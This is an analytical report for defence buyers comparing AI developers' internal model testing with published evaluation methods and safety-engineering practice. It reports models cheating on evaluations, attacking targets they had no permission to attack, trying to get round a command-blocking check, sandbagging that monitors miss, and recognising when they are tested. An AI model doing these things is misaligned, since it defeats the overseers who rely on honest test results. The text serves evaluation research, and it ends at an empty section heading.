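# Internal testing at large AI developers compared with published test methods, and what defence buyers can verify

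## What is being compared: developers' internal tests and published test methods

Verification, validation, testing and evaluation (VVT&E) produces evidence that a system meets its specification and suits its use. Defence ministries have done this for decades with aircraft, radios and missiles. They now also buy general-purpose AI models from frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that train the most capable models.

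Suppose a ministry wants a model to summarise intelligence reports, and the developer says that its staff have tested the model thoroughly. The developer describes some of this testing in the system card, a document published with the model that reports its tests and safety decisions. It keeps the test questions, many of the procedures and the model's inner workings private. The ministry has its own public test handbooks, but they were written mostly for other kinds of system. It therefore has to weigh a claim it cannot inspect against methods that may not fit the product.

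Internal testing means tests that a developer runs on its own models using methods, data or access that it does not make fully public. A published method is described publicly in enough detail for another competent team to apply it. A score in a system card without the questions, prompts and scoring rule behind it is a result of internal testing, even though the score is public. Developers also run public benchmarks in-house, so the same team may do both kinds of work.

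### Verification, validation, testing and evaluation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposes definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025). The draft uses "evaluation" as the broad term for determining, by a clear and documented method, how far something meets a set of criteria. It treats verification and validation as evaluations with particular goals, and testing as one of several ways to carry out an evaluation.

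Suppose the ministry's specification requires each summary to be no longer than 300 words, trace every statement to a passage in the source report, show the source's reliability grade at the top, and arrive within a minute. Verification checks the summariser against these four requirements, while validation checks whether the summaries serve the analysts who read them. The specification doesn't mention hedges, so the model could turn "the unit has probably moved" into "the unit has moved", pass verification and still mislead its readers. NIST notes that validation, unlike verification, requires insight into the user. A developer can verify the summariser using the specification, but needs to learn how the analysts work to validate it.

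NIST uses "testing" to mean a strictly specified, repeatable procedure that measures something. For example, the ministry might run a thousand old reports through the model with a fixed prompt and count the unsupported statements. Interviews with analysts are a form of evaluation but not testing.

VVT&E, TEVV (NIST's order of the letters) and T&E (the usual form in US defence documents) all refer to this family of activities, but sources define the individual words differently. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a UK framework for civil government, uses "testing" for checking the whole system and "evaluation" for assessing the model inside it. A draft from ISO/IEC (2025), the joint standards work of two international bodies, treats evaluation and testing as separate activities. Machine-learning engineers use "validation" for checking a model's learning and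 tuning its settings during development, and the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI, follows this usage in its definition of validation datasets. An engineer who reports good validation results may mean only that the model did well on these checks, while a defence tester takes the report to mean that the product suits its mission.

### Model, agent and fielded system

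A buyer also has to ask whether the developer tested the model alone, an agent or the fielded system. The model alone takes in text and returns text. An agent is a model with instructions, tools and permission to take several steps by itself. It might search the ministry's archive, open the relevant reports and file a summary. The fielded system is that agent on the ministry's network, with classified data, a user interface, and analysts working to a deadline under their own procedures.

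Each level has its own faults. The model may invent a date. The agent may open the wrong report, or follow an instruction that an adversary has planted in one. In the fielded system, analysts may stop reading the original reports because the summaries are usually right, and so miss the invented date. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists automation bias, people's tendency to misjudge how dependable an automated system is, as something that can distort trials of human-AI teams, and a test of the model alone cannot detect this bias.

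Engineers normally test such layered systems part by part, then test how the parts work together. NIST warns that this is hard with AI because a model's unpredictable behaviour makes it difficult to reason about its effect on the systems built on it. Components that do well in one evaluation may do worse once people and organisations interact with them differently. A good result for the model is therefore weak evidence of how well the agent will perform, and weaker evidence of how well the analysts' office will.

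### The published side

US defence guidance is detailed, but most of it does not cover generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing, the trials that show whether a system works in realistic military conditions, concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. A typical case is a classifier that picks out vehicles in photographs. The manual does not apply to generative AI, and the department promises to update it once the procedures for such systems mature.

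The manual carefully separates four datasets. Developers train on the first and tune on the second. They share the third with the government's testers so that both sides measure the model in the same way. The fourth, the independent test dataset, has no items in common with the others, and the testers never show it to the developer. It also contains unfamiliar and erroneous inputs to test how the model performs when conditions change. This arrangement does not require the model to be a classifier, so a ministry could withhold a set of intelligence reports in the same way. Scoring is harder to adapt, because a photograph either shows a tank or does not, while two good summaries of the same report can differ in nearly every word.

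The Department of Defense's guidebook of February 2025 covers developmental testing, which is done while a system is still being built. According to the guidebook, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because their outputs are unpredictable, small changes in the input can alter those outputs, and the models are opaque. As partial remedies, it recommends that testers join development early and use formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that software has a given property. It leaves the testing of generative AI to later editions. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025), a presentation of the guidebook from the Institute for Defense Analyses, confirmed that a second edition would cover it.

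A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers machines that act physically without continuous human control. Its methods include adversarial testing and assurance cases (a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two). Both would be useful for testing a summariser, but the guidebook's stated scope excludes human decision aids that do not act physically and commercial systems not intended for military use.

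The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced a toolkit for generative AI in *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). Earlier that year, DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the office had given Scale AI a one-year contract to build evaluation sets for military tasks such as organising the findings of after-action reports, which is close to the summariser's task. A test set from such a contract counts as a published method only if the office releases enough of it for others to use.

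The civilian standards are broader and less detailed. NIST's document is an outline for a framework, and the agency does not expect the eventual draft to prescribe particular methods because the field is changing too fast. It plans to submit the draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in ISO/IEC work on AI, and that committee may then propose it as an international standard. ISO/IEC's own draft on verification and validation is more technical and covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation. The first two offer little for language models, since NIST considers formal verification of large models generally out of reach and the draft covers simulation in the context of machines such as autonomous vehicles. That leaves evaluation, which includes benchmarking and measures of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Members of the ISO/IEC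 committee voted on the draft between July and September 2025, and it returned to the committee in October.

Britain's civil framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, covers generative and agentic systems. For agents, it directs testers to examine how the system handles novel situations, whether it games its specified goals, and whether a human can still intervene. It is a shared starting point for departments to adapt, so a team must still design the actual tests. The Ministry of Defence has a separate directive, JSP 936, on dependable AI in its own systems.

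Open tools and benchmarks fill part of the gap. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a framework for evaluating language models, such as HELM, lets any team run many benchmarks in the same way. These come closest to the definition of a published method, since anyone outside the developer can download them and repeat the measurement. But once the questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memorised answers.

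### The private side

The tests a developer can run internally depend largely on its access to the model, which comes in three grades. A tester with black-box access sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access lets the tester examine the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and the computations that use them.

Suppose the summariser leaves out a paragraph about a second convoy. A black-box tester can confirm that the paragraph is missing and vary the report to see when this happens. A grey-box tester might read the raw chain of thought, the intermediate text that the model writes before its answer, and find a line that treats the second convoy as a duplicate of the first. That line is a useful lead, but the chain of thought may not fully explain how the model reached its output. A white-box tester can look for the cause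 in the model's computations, or train the model further to see what else it can do. Developers have all of this access by default, while their customers often see only a summary of the chain of thought.

Developers also have private test sets, which they can keep out of training data if they are careful. They can see from records of ordinary use what customers ask for and where the model fails, on a scale that no test team could reproduce. The staff who trained a model also have an early advantage in elicitation, the effort to draw out its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and sometimes safer.

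Having these means of testing does not show that a developer used them well. A company that can read raw chains of thought may not have read them before release, or its readers may not have known what to look for. According to NIST, the developer has deep insight into the model but is unlikely to know how the end user will employ it, while the end user, here the ministry, knows the requirements but lacks the technical insight. The developer's records of commercial use, for example, will contain few classified reports.

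Under the US Department of Defense's manual, test organisations work with the programme manager on contract terms that give them the training and validation data, the model's architecture and trained parameters, and the training methods, in enough detail to check the developer's own results. This goes beyond white-box access. But the manual does not apply to generative AI, so it gives the summariser's buyer no procedure for getting the same access.

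### Five meanings of "outperform"

The statement that developers' testing outperforms published methods could mean at least five different things, and each calls for its own measurement.

| Meaning | What to measure | For the summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Finds more real faults | Share of all real faults that the testers find | Known errors caught before delivery |
| Raises fewer false alarms | Share of reported faults that prove real | Reported errors that analysts confirm |
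| Predicts behaviour in use | Gap between the failure rate in the test and in service | Unsupported statements per hundred summaries, test against office |
| Covers more of the relevant risks | Share of the buyer's listed risks with at least one sound test | Invention, omission, leaks, planted instructions |
| Delivers results in time | Whether results for the right version arrive before the decision | Report in hand when the ministry signs |

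Recall is the share of real faults that a test finds, and precision is the share of reported faults that are real. Improving one often lowers the other. In an invented example, a summariser has 50 real faults. One team reports 60 faults, of which 40 are real, so its recall is 80% and its precision 67%. Another reports 22, of which 20 are real, so its recall is 40% and its precision 91%. A ministry worried about a rare disaster would prefer the first team, while one with two engineers to investigate every report might prefer the second. In practice, recall is hard to measure because nobody knows the total number of real faults. Testers can get round this by planting faults in a model and counting how many a method finds.

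Prediction depends on how closely the data resemble the intended mission environment, which the Department of Defense's guidebook calls representativeness. Realistic data may not be enough with the newest models, because some can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Coverage is how many of the listed risks a team tests for, which is separate from how well it tests for each one. A team could catch nearly every date the agent invents but never check whether it leaks a source's name. The listed risks are also the buyer's, and a developer that sells to millions of customers has good reason to start with a different list.

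As for time, the guidebook notes how quickly configurations change during testing, and NIST regards evaluation results in general as time-bound. A method can easily be better on one measure and worse on another. A developer's automated suite might run overnight on every new version and still predict little about use in the analysts' office. A three-month trial with twenty analysts would probably predict that use far better, but the developer may have replaced the model by the time the report is ready. Anyone who claims that one side tests better should say on which of the five measures, and whether they mean the model, the agent or the fielded system.

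There are three views on how developers' internal testing compares with published methods. The first is that internal testing is better than anything in the published literature, because no outsider has comparable access, data or staff. The second is that it falls short of what established safety engineering already requires in other fields, however good the developers' access. The third is that nobody can tell from the public record which of these is right, because the evidence needed is private.

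## The case that developers test better than published methods allow

Developers can observe far more of their models than anyone else can, so their tests can find more. One example is red-teaming, in which people or other models attack a model to find its weaknesses. OpenAI reports in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with its new flagship model, that many of its red-teamers could read the model's chain of thought and the company's internal safeguard policies. OpenAI claims that this gives them "a significant advantage in identifying weaknesses and refining jailbreaks". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

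Some outsiders agree that access matters this much. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and noted that it cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring because OpenAI had found such incidents by monitoring use by its own staff. It would worry more about a later model that seemed to behave well, since that model might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR wrote that ruling this out "requires deep access to internal systems", which a traditional pre-release evaluation does not provide.

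The case for internal testing is that outsiders cannot run some of the most informative tests, and that the tests anyone can run lose their value as models train on them or become too capable for them.

### Weights, activations and raw reasoning

A developer that holds a model's weights can make a modified version for testing. Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score on a dangerous task may mean that the model cannot do the task or only that it refuses to. Developers can distinguish the two by testing a helpful-only variant, a copy with reduced safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a test in which such a variant planned and ran a simulated covert influence campaign. The variant performed better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1, another Anthropic model.

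OpenAI's biology tests show how much this can matter. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%. A black-box tester can calculate both figures but cannot reliably tell where between them the model's ability lies. On a harder task, predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, OpenAI also ran a helpful-only model. It scored 0.45 against Astra's 0.42, so refusals explained little of Astra's low score. Both scores were below OpenAI's provisional threshold for concern, which was 0.75.

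White-box access also lets developers examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes three tools that the company used for this in its alignment assessment, which checks whether the model acts as its developer intends. Sparse autoencoders pick out recurring patterns in the activations, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Attribution graphs trace which of these patterns contributed to an output. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In the case of the missing second convoy, tools like these might show whether the summariser's activations represented the convoy at all.

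Raw chains of thought reveal options that a model considered but did not act on. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test around the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a public set of hacking exercises. In the test infrastructure it planted a honeypot, an easier target that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra in none. OpenAI also read the reasoning for signs that the models were considering contacting other agents, as had happened in July. Sol speculated about this in 43% of a sample of runs and Astra in under 4%, while Astra arguably attempted contact in only 0.2%. A black-box tester would have seen the attempts but none of the speculation. Customers may not even get reliable summaries of the reasoning. When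 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattacks.

### Earlier versions and knowledge of the training data

Developers save copies of a model during training, and comparing these copies can show when a behaviour appeared. OpenAI measured how well Astra could follow instructions about the form of its chain of thought, such as alternating capital and small letters. This matters because a model that can shape its visible reasoning may also be able to hide something in it. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that, unlike in previous models, this control grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results.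 An outsider with only the finished models could not trace the change to a stage of training.

Testing earlier versions of a model can also expose a bad test. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. OpenAI read the transcripts and noticed that some partly trained versions of Astra had worked out the number from a variable whose name included "single_true". It has since retired the test, partly for this reason. Anthropic also included two partly trained snapshots in a search for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, that covered 1,000 transcripts, according to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

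Knowledge of the training data helps a developer interpret a good result. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a safety check called Auto-review, in which a second model blocks risky commands. OpenAI tested what its models do after a block. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round it in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. An outsider could write a similar test, but could not tell whether Astra had been trained on a nearly identical one. OpenAI could say that it had built the test after Astra's training ended. It could also disclose that training had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in general, which makes Astra's result less surprising.

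Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 bases part of its safety argument on knowledge of how the model was trained. It cites the incentives that training gave the model and argues that there was little risk of contamination, the leaking of test material into training data. Someone who sees only the model's answers cannot make either argument.

### Records of real use and large computing budgets

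OpenAI used its employees' past work to estimate how Astra would behave inside the company. It took 54,218 tasks that staff had given to Codex, kept the earlier part of each conversation fixed, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn. Another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor, which is a model that checks another model's work for misbehaviour, graded each result from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 or above, and Sol received 73. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the launch, puts this result among the most important facts about Astra's safety.

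This is the developers' best evidence on how well a test predicts behaviour in use, the measure that matters most to a ministry. OpenAI also tested the simulation itself by asking a model to pick the genuine run from a pair. The model chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would have meant that it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning still showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Even without the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer grade 3 flags than Sol. A black-box tester has no such archive to replay. But OpenAI's archive consists of its own engineers' work, and the company says that the results are more useful as a signal about internal deployment than as a measure of safety outside. The results are an even weaker guide to how the models would behave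 when used by intelligence analysts.

Customers' complaints are another source. OpenAI collects ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error, removes identifying details, and checks whether a new model makes the same mistake. A developer could improve a summariser in the same way if the ministry were willing to share its complaints. Anthropic has added scenarios modelled on real incidents to its alignment testing, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Its main alignment test is an automated audit of the model's behaviour in simulated situations. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) gives the number of situations as roughly 2,000.

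Some questions concern the developer's own workplace, such as whether AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's research and development. Anthropic's internal measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI. METR (2026) studied a similar question from outside, partly by giving Claude Opus 5.5 five tasks during 10 business days of API access (sending requests to the model through the developer's servers). Such tasks can show what the model can do, but not how quickly Anthropic's staff are working.

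A large computing budget lets a developer search longer for rare failures. One measured portion of OpenAI's automated jailbreak testing on Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single chip, not counting the computing used by the attacking models. The wider search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), and OpenAI then added defences. A wealthy outsider could buy many attempts, but would learn less from each failure without access to the chain of thought and the safeguard policies.

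The length of a test also affects its result. OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, with no expert guidance and up to 64 subagents working on parts of the problem. Astra took 29 hours to succeed against a version that lacked some protections and a further 12 hours to succeed against the official release, so an evaluator who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure.

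### Test sets kept out of training

ExploitBench is a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100% on it, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspected that some of this material was in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used it to take control.

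OpenAI therefore built a private version that contains only flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that much of its skill was real even if the perfect public score was inflated. Astra also found two flaws that nobody had reported. For its coronavirus test, OpenAI obtained unpublished measurements from an academic laboratory, so the answers could not have been on the internet.

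Outsiders can match this advantage more easily than the others. A ministry can hold back a set of its own reports for testing, but it cannot search the training data for close copies of its questions. If it runs the test on the developer's servers, it also loses control of the questions.

### How published tests wear out

The second part of the case is that tests anyone can run have flaws. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software and scores each fix with automated tests. OpenAI audited 138 of its problems in February 2026 and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them. It had chosen problems that models often failed, so the figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. In July 2026 OpenAI examined 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, and judged about 30% of them to be broken. Tests that reject correct fixes make a model look worse than it is, while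 problems it saw in training make it look better. When a benchmark has both faults, a reader cannot tell whether the score is too high or too low.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol broke down for a different reason, which was that the model cheated. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored runs in which Sol cheated.

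| How METR scored cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend in AI and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. When its own test failed, METR relied partly on the developer's evidence, as supporters of internal testing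 would expect.

In the same episode, OpenAI gave METR raw chains of thought and a version of Sol without the usual safeguards, but the tasks were still too easy to cheat on and too short for the model. Private tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI thinks its unpublished set of 60 laboratory questions may be saturated, meaning that scores are so high that the test no longer separates one model from another. *Claude Opus 5*, a post on the blog thezvi, complains that Anthropic's autonomy tests are fully saturated and that the company is "going on vibes". This is a reason to develop new tests, and it favours developers only to the extent that they can replace old tests faster than outsiders can.

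### Limits of the case

Nearly all the evidence for this view comes from the developers themselves. OpenAI misconfigured HealthBench, a public test of medical answers, when it evaluated Astra, and on 22 September 2026 it corrected the scores it had published 19 days earlier. Anyone with access to Astra can rerun HealthBench to check for such a mistake, but only OpenAI can rerun the 54,218 Codex tasks, and the system card leaves out much of what a reader would need to judge them. METR's reports are a partial check, but the one on Sol needed OpenAI's approval, and Anthropic could edit the summary on Opus 5.5. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

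Access also helps only to the extent that the methods using it work. OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the chain of thought detected sandbagging in fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". In a separate sabotage test, monitors that could read the model's actions did significantly better than those that read only its reasoning. A customer that runs an agent on its own network can often record the agent's actions without special access.

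Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Before those incidents, Anthropic had not given the higher rating, even with full access to its own models.

Finally, much of developers' private testing uses methods that are already public or soon will be. OpenAI used tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025 to measure how easily a monitor can follow Astra's reasoning. It measured Astra's control over that reasoning with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks published in 2026. OpenAI released MLE-Bench, its test of machine-learning engineering, in 2024 and now uses a revised version. A developer's lead in method may therefore last only months, but its lead in access lasts longer because publishing a test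 does not give others the model internals needed to run it. A ministry can download CoT-Control today, but using it requires reading the model's raw reasoning, so the ministry needs an open-weight model or a special agreement with the developer.

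## The case that developers' testing falls short of established safety engineering

Before they test a system, safety engineers work out what harm a failure could do and how often the user can accept it. Unless someone does this for bad summaries, a developer can read every chain of thought its model produces and still not know whether the model is fit to summarise intelligence reports for a ministry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers skip this work but keep its vocabulary, which they call "safety revisionism". They worry that a ministry will take a developer's "safety case" or "red-teaming" as a sign that a model meets a military standard when nobody has tested it against one.

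Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer who used to work at OpenAI. She and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies.

### How safety engineers get from a hazard to a test

Safety engineers begin with one use of a system in one setting. They list the hazards, agree on a tolerable level of risk, add safeguards, and test whether the system stays within that level.

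A recent incident shows one hazard for the summariser. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) reports that US forces had prepared to act on a false report about a Chinese ship during the war with Iran. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* retells the CNN account in more detail. An analyst gave a chatbot the ship's manifest and some classified signals intelligence, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a formal report. Aircraft were in the air and a boarding party was preparing when officials took a closer look. The account rests on unnamed sources, and CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

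A safety engineer might record the hazard as "the summary names a cargo that the source does not, and a commander acts on it". In fault tree analysis, the engineer works backwards from that hazard to its possible causes: the model invents the cargo, the analyst doesn't check it, and nothing in the report shows that AI wrote it. In failure modes and effects analysis, the engineer lists each way a part can fail and traces the harm that follows. The engineer can then identify a safeguard for each cause, such as software that looks up every cargo in the source before the summary goes out.

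Someone must also decide how often that safeguard may fail. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the mathematical analysis of risk. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which is close to the routine risks that people already accept. He thought that engineers in a democracy should estimate the risk and let others decide whether to accept it.

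Engineers can express such a limit as a safety integrity level (SIL), which sets how often a safeguard may fail when someone needs it. For each of the four levels, the table shows how many trials in a row a safeguard must pass to establish with 95% confidence that its failure rate is within the level's upper limit.

| Level | Tolerable failure rate when needed | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
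| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 29,956 |

The last column is based on the fact that a safeguard that fails with probability *p* passes *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester needs an *n* large enough to bring this below 5%. To show by this standard that the cargo check misses fewer than one invented cargo in a hundred, the ministry must test it on 299 summaries with invented cargoes and find no misses. The summaries must also resemble the ones analysts will see.

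The US Department of Defense has its own version of this procedure, *MIL-STD-882 System Safety*, which a contract can require a supplier to follow. Under it, engineers eliminate hazards where they can and minimise the risk from the rest. The standard covers software as well as hardware.

### What developers test instead

Khlaaf and Myers West say that developers mostly test a model's capabilities and alignment. Neither kind of test starts from a particular use, so neither produces a list of hazards or a failure rate to compare with a limit. They contrast this with aviation, where regulators approve a specific aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. They argue that a model's results on puzzles and other generic tasks provide little evidence of how it would perform in intelligence gathering or finding targets.

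Khlaaf and Myers West's main example of a borrowed term is the safety case, an assurance case that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. Under Google DeepMind's safety framework, the company would set a target for robustness on the basis of a safety case. Khlaaf and Myers West object that risk analysis should set the target, and the safety case should then show that the system meets it. They also criticise developers' claims that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", because the developers don't define a catastrophe or say what probability of one they would accept.

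They also reject comparisons with people, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. A model that makes fewer mistakes than the average analyst may still make some that no analyst would. OpenAI's expert baseline on laboratory questions shows how a model compares with experts but does not set a limit on harm.

Later studies support the complaint about thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the novelty of the field explains only part of the gap. The scores cover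 written commitments, however, and a company may test better or worse than its policy requires.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that developers' risk thresholds were often implicit and did not rest on measurable evidence of harm. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), most developers' policies compare a new model's risk with that of existing models. Risk can then grow with each release without any single release looking unacceptable.

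### Red-teaming and stress testing

In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds. AI developers instead use red-teaming to find harmful outputs and improve the model's safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West think developers probably wanted boundary or stress testing, which feeds a system unusual and extreme inputs to find unknown ways it can fail.

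Suppose the ministry's specification covers reports of up to 40 pages in English or Arabic. A boundary test would use reports of 39, 40 and 41 pages in each language. A stress test would use harder inputs, such as a 100-page report, a poor scan or two sources that contradict each other, and record the point at which the summaries go wrong. Arabic is a sensible choice because Khlaaf and Myers West cite evidence that large general-purpose models, known as foundation models, are less accurate in it. They also cite reports that Israeli forces used such models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications.

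SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), from a workshop on AI and systems engineering, recommends a more systematic form of testing called optimisation-based falsification. The tester states a safety assumption, such as "every cargo in the summary appears in the source", and a search program looks for an input that makes it false.

Stress testing shows the ministry the summariser's limits. Red-teaming produces a list of successful attacks, and the ministry cannot tell from a list of twelve how often an ordinary report will cause trouble. But the two methods use similar techniques. OpenAI's automated jailbreak testing also searched for inputs that broke an assumption, namely that Astra would refuse to help with attacks. Developers therefore have the tools for stress testing but lack the ministry's specification.

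### A seller that reports on its own product

Developers design, run and report most of their own tests, and they earn money when the model ships. This gives them a reason to choose clean, short reports over garbled ones, or to stop testing once they get a good result. If a model has a 20% chance of passing a test on each run, a developer that runs the test up to five times and reports the first pass has a 67% chance of reporting a pass.

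AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes contracts under which AI companies were to give the US military "risk forecasting" about dangers that could include their own products. Khlaaf told The Intercept, which reported on the contracts, that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessment would serve the public better. She also questioned whether the companies were fit to forecast risks, since OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests.

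A conflict of interest doesn't prove that anyone acted on it. OpenAI has published results that hurt its own case and admitted that it would probably miss covert sandbagging. But high-risk industries rely on internal checks to keep commercial pressure away from safety decisions, and AI developers promise few of them. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the 12 companies zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

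### The Pentagon's frontier AI contracts

In 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. DefenseScoop asked the office what it had done to show that the models could be trusted for defence work (*Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*). An official replied that the department would assess their risks during prototyping and was following "risk management practices", but declined to say more.

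Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was the first head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which later became part of that office. He told DefenseScoop that the official should have talked about test and evaluation and about working with the companies to understand their own testing. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their models' weights, which would let the government do far more. He was happy for staff to experiment, but before operational use he wanted both the companies' internal results and the government's own tests.

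Khlaaf was more critical. She said that testing and evaluation normally take much longer than these contracts allow, and that the models would probably not meet the usual defence thresholds. She also thought experiments could do harm. If the military trains a model further on secret data, outsiders may be able to extract that data from the model's answers, and small errors in office work can carry through to military decisions. She based her view of the models on public information, and the official's silence does not show that the department had run no tests.

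Anthropic was the only one of the four companies to reply. It said that it carried out "rigorous safety testing", held a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, and did well on public leaderboards for resisting jailbreaks and avoiding invented answers. It gave no details of tests for the Pentagon and said that it does not share its weights. Khlaaf and Myers West had objected to this kind of evidence a few months earlier. A certificate for the company's management system and leaderboards that compare models on general tasks would not tell a ministry how often its summariser would invent a ship's cargo.

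### Replies to the critique

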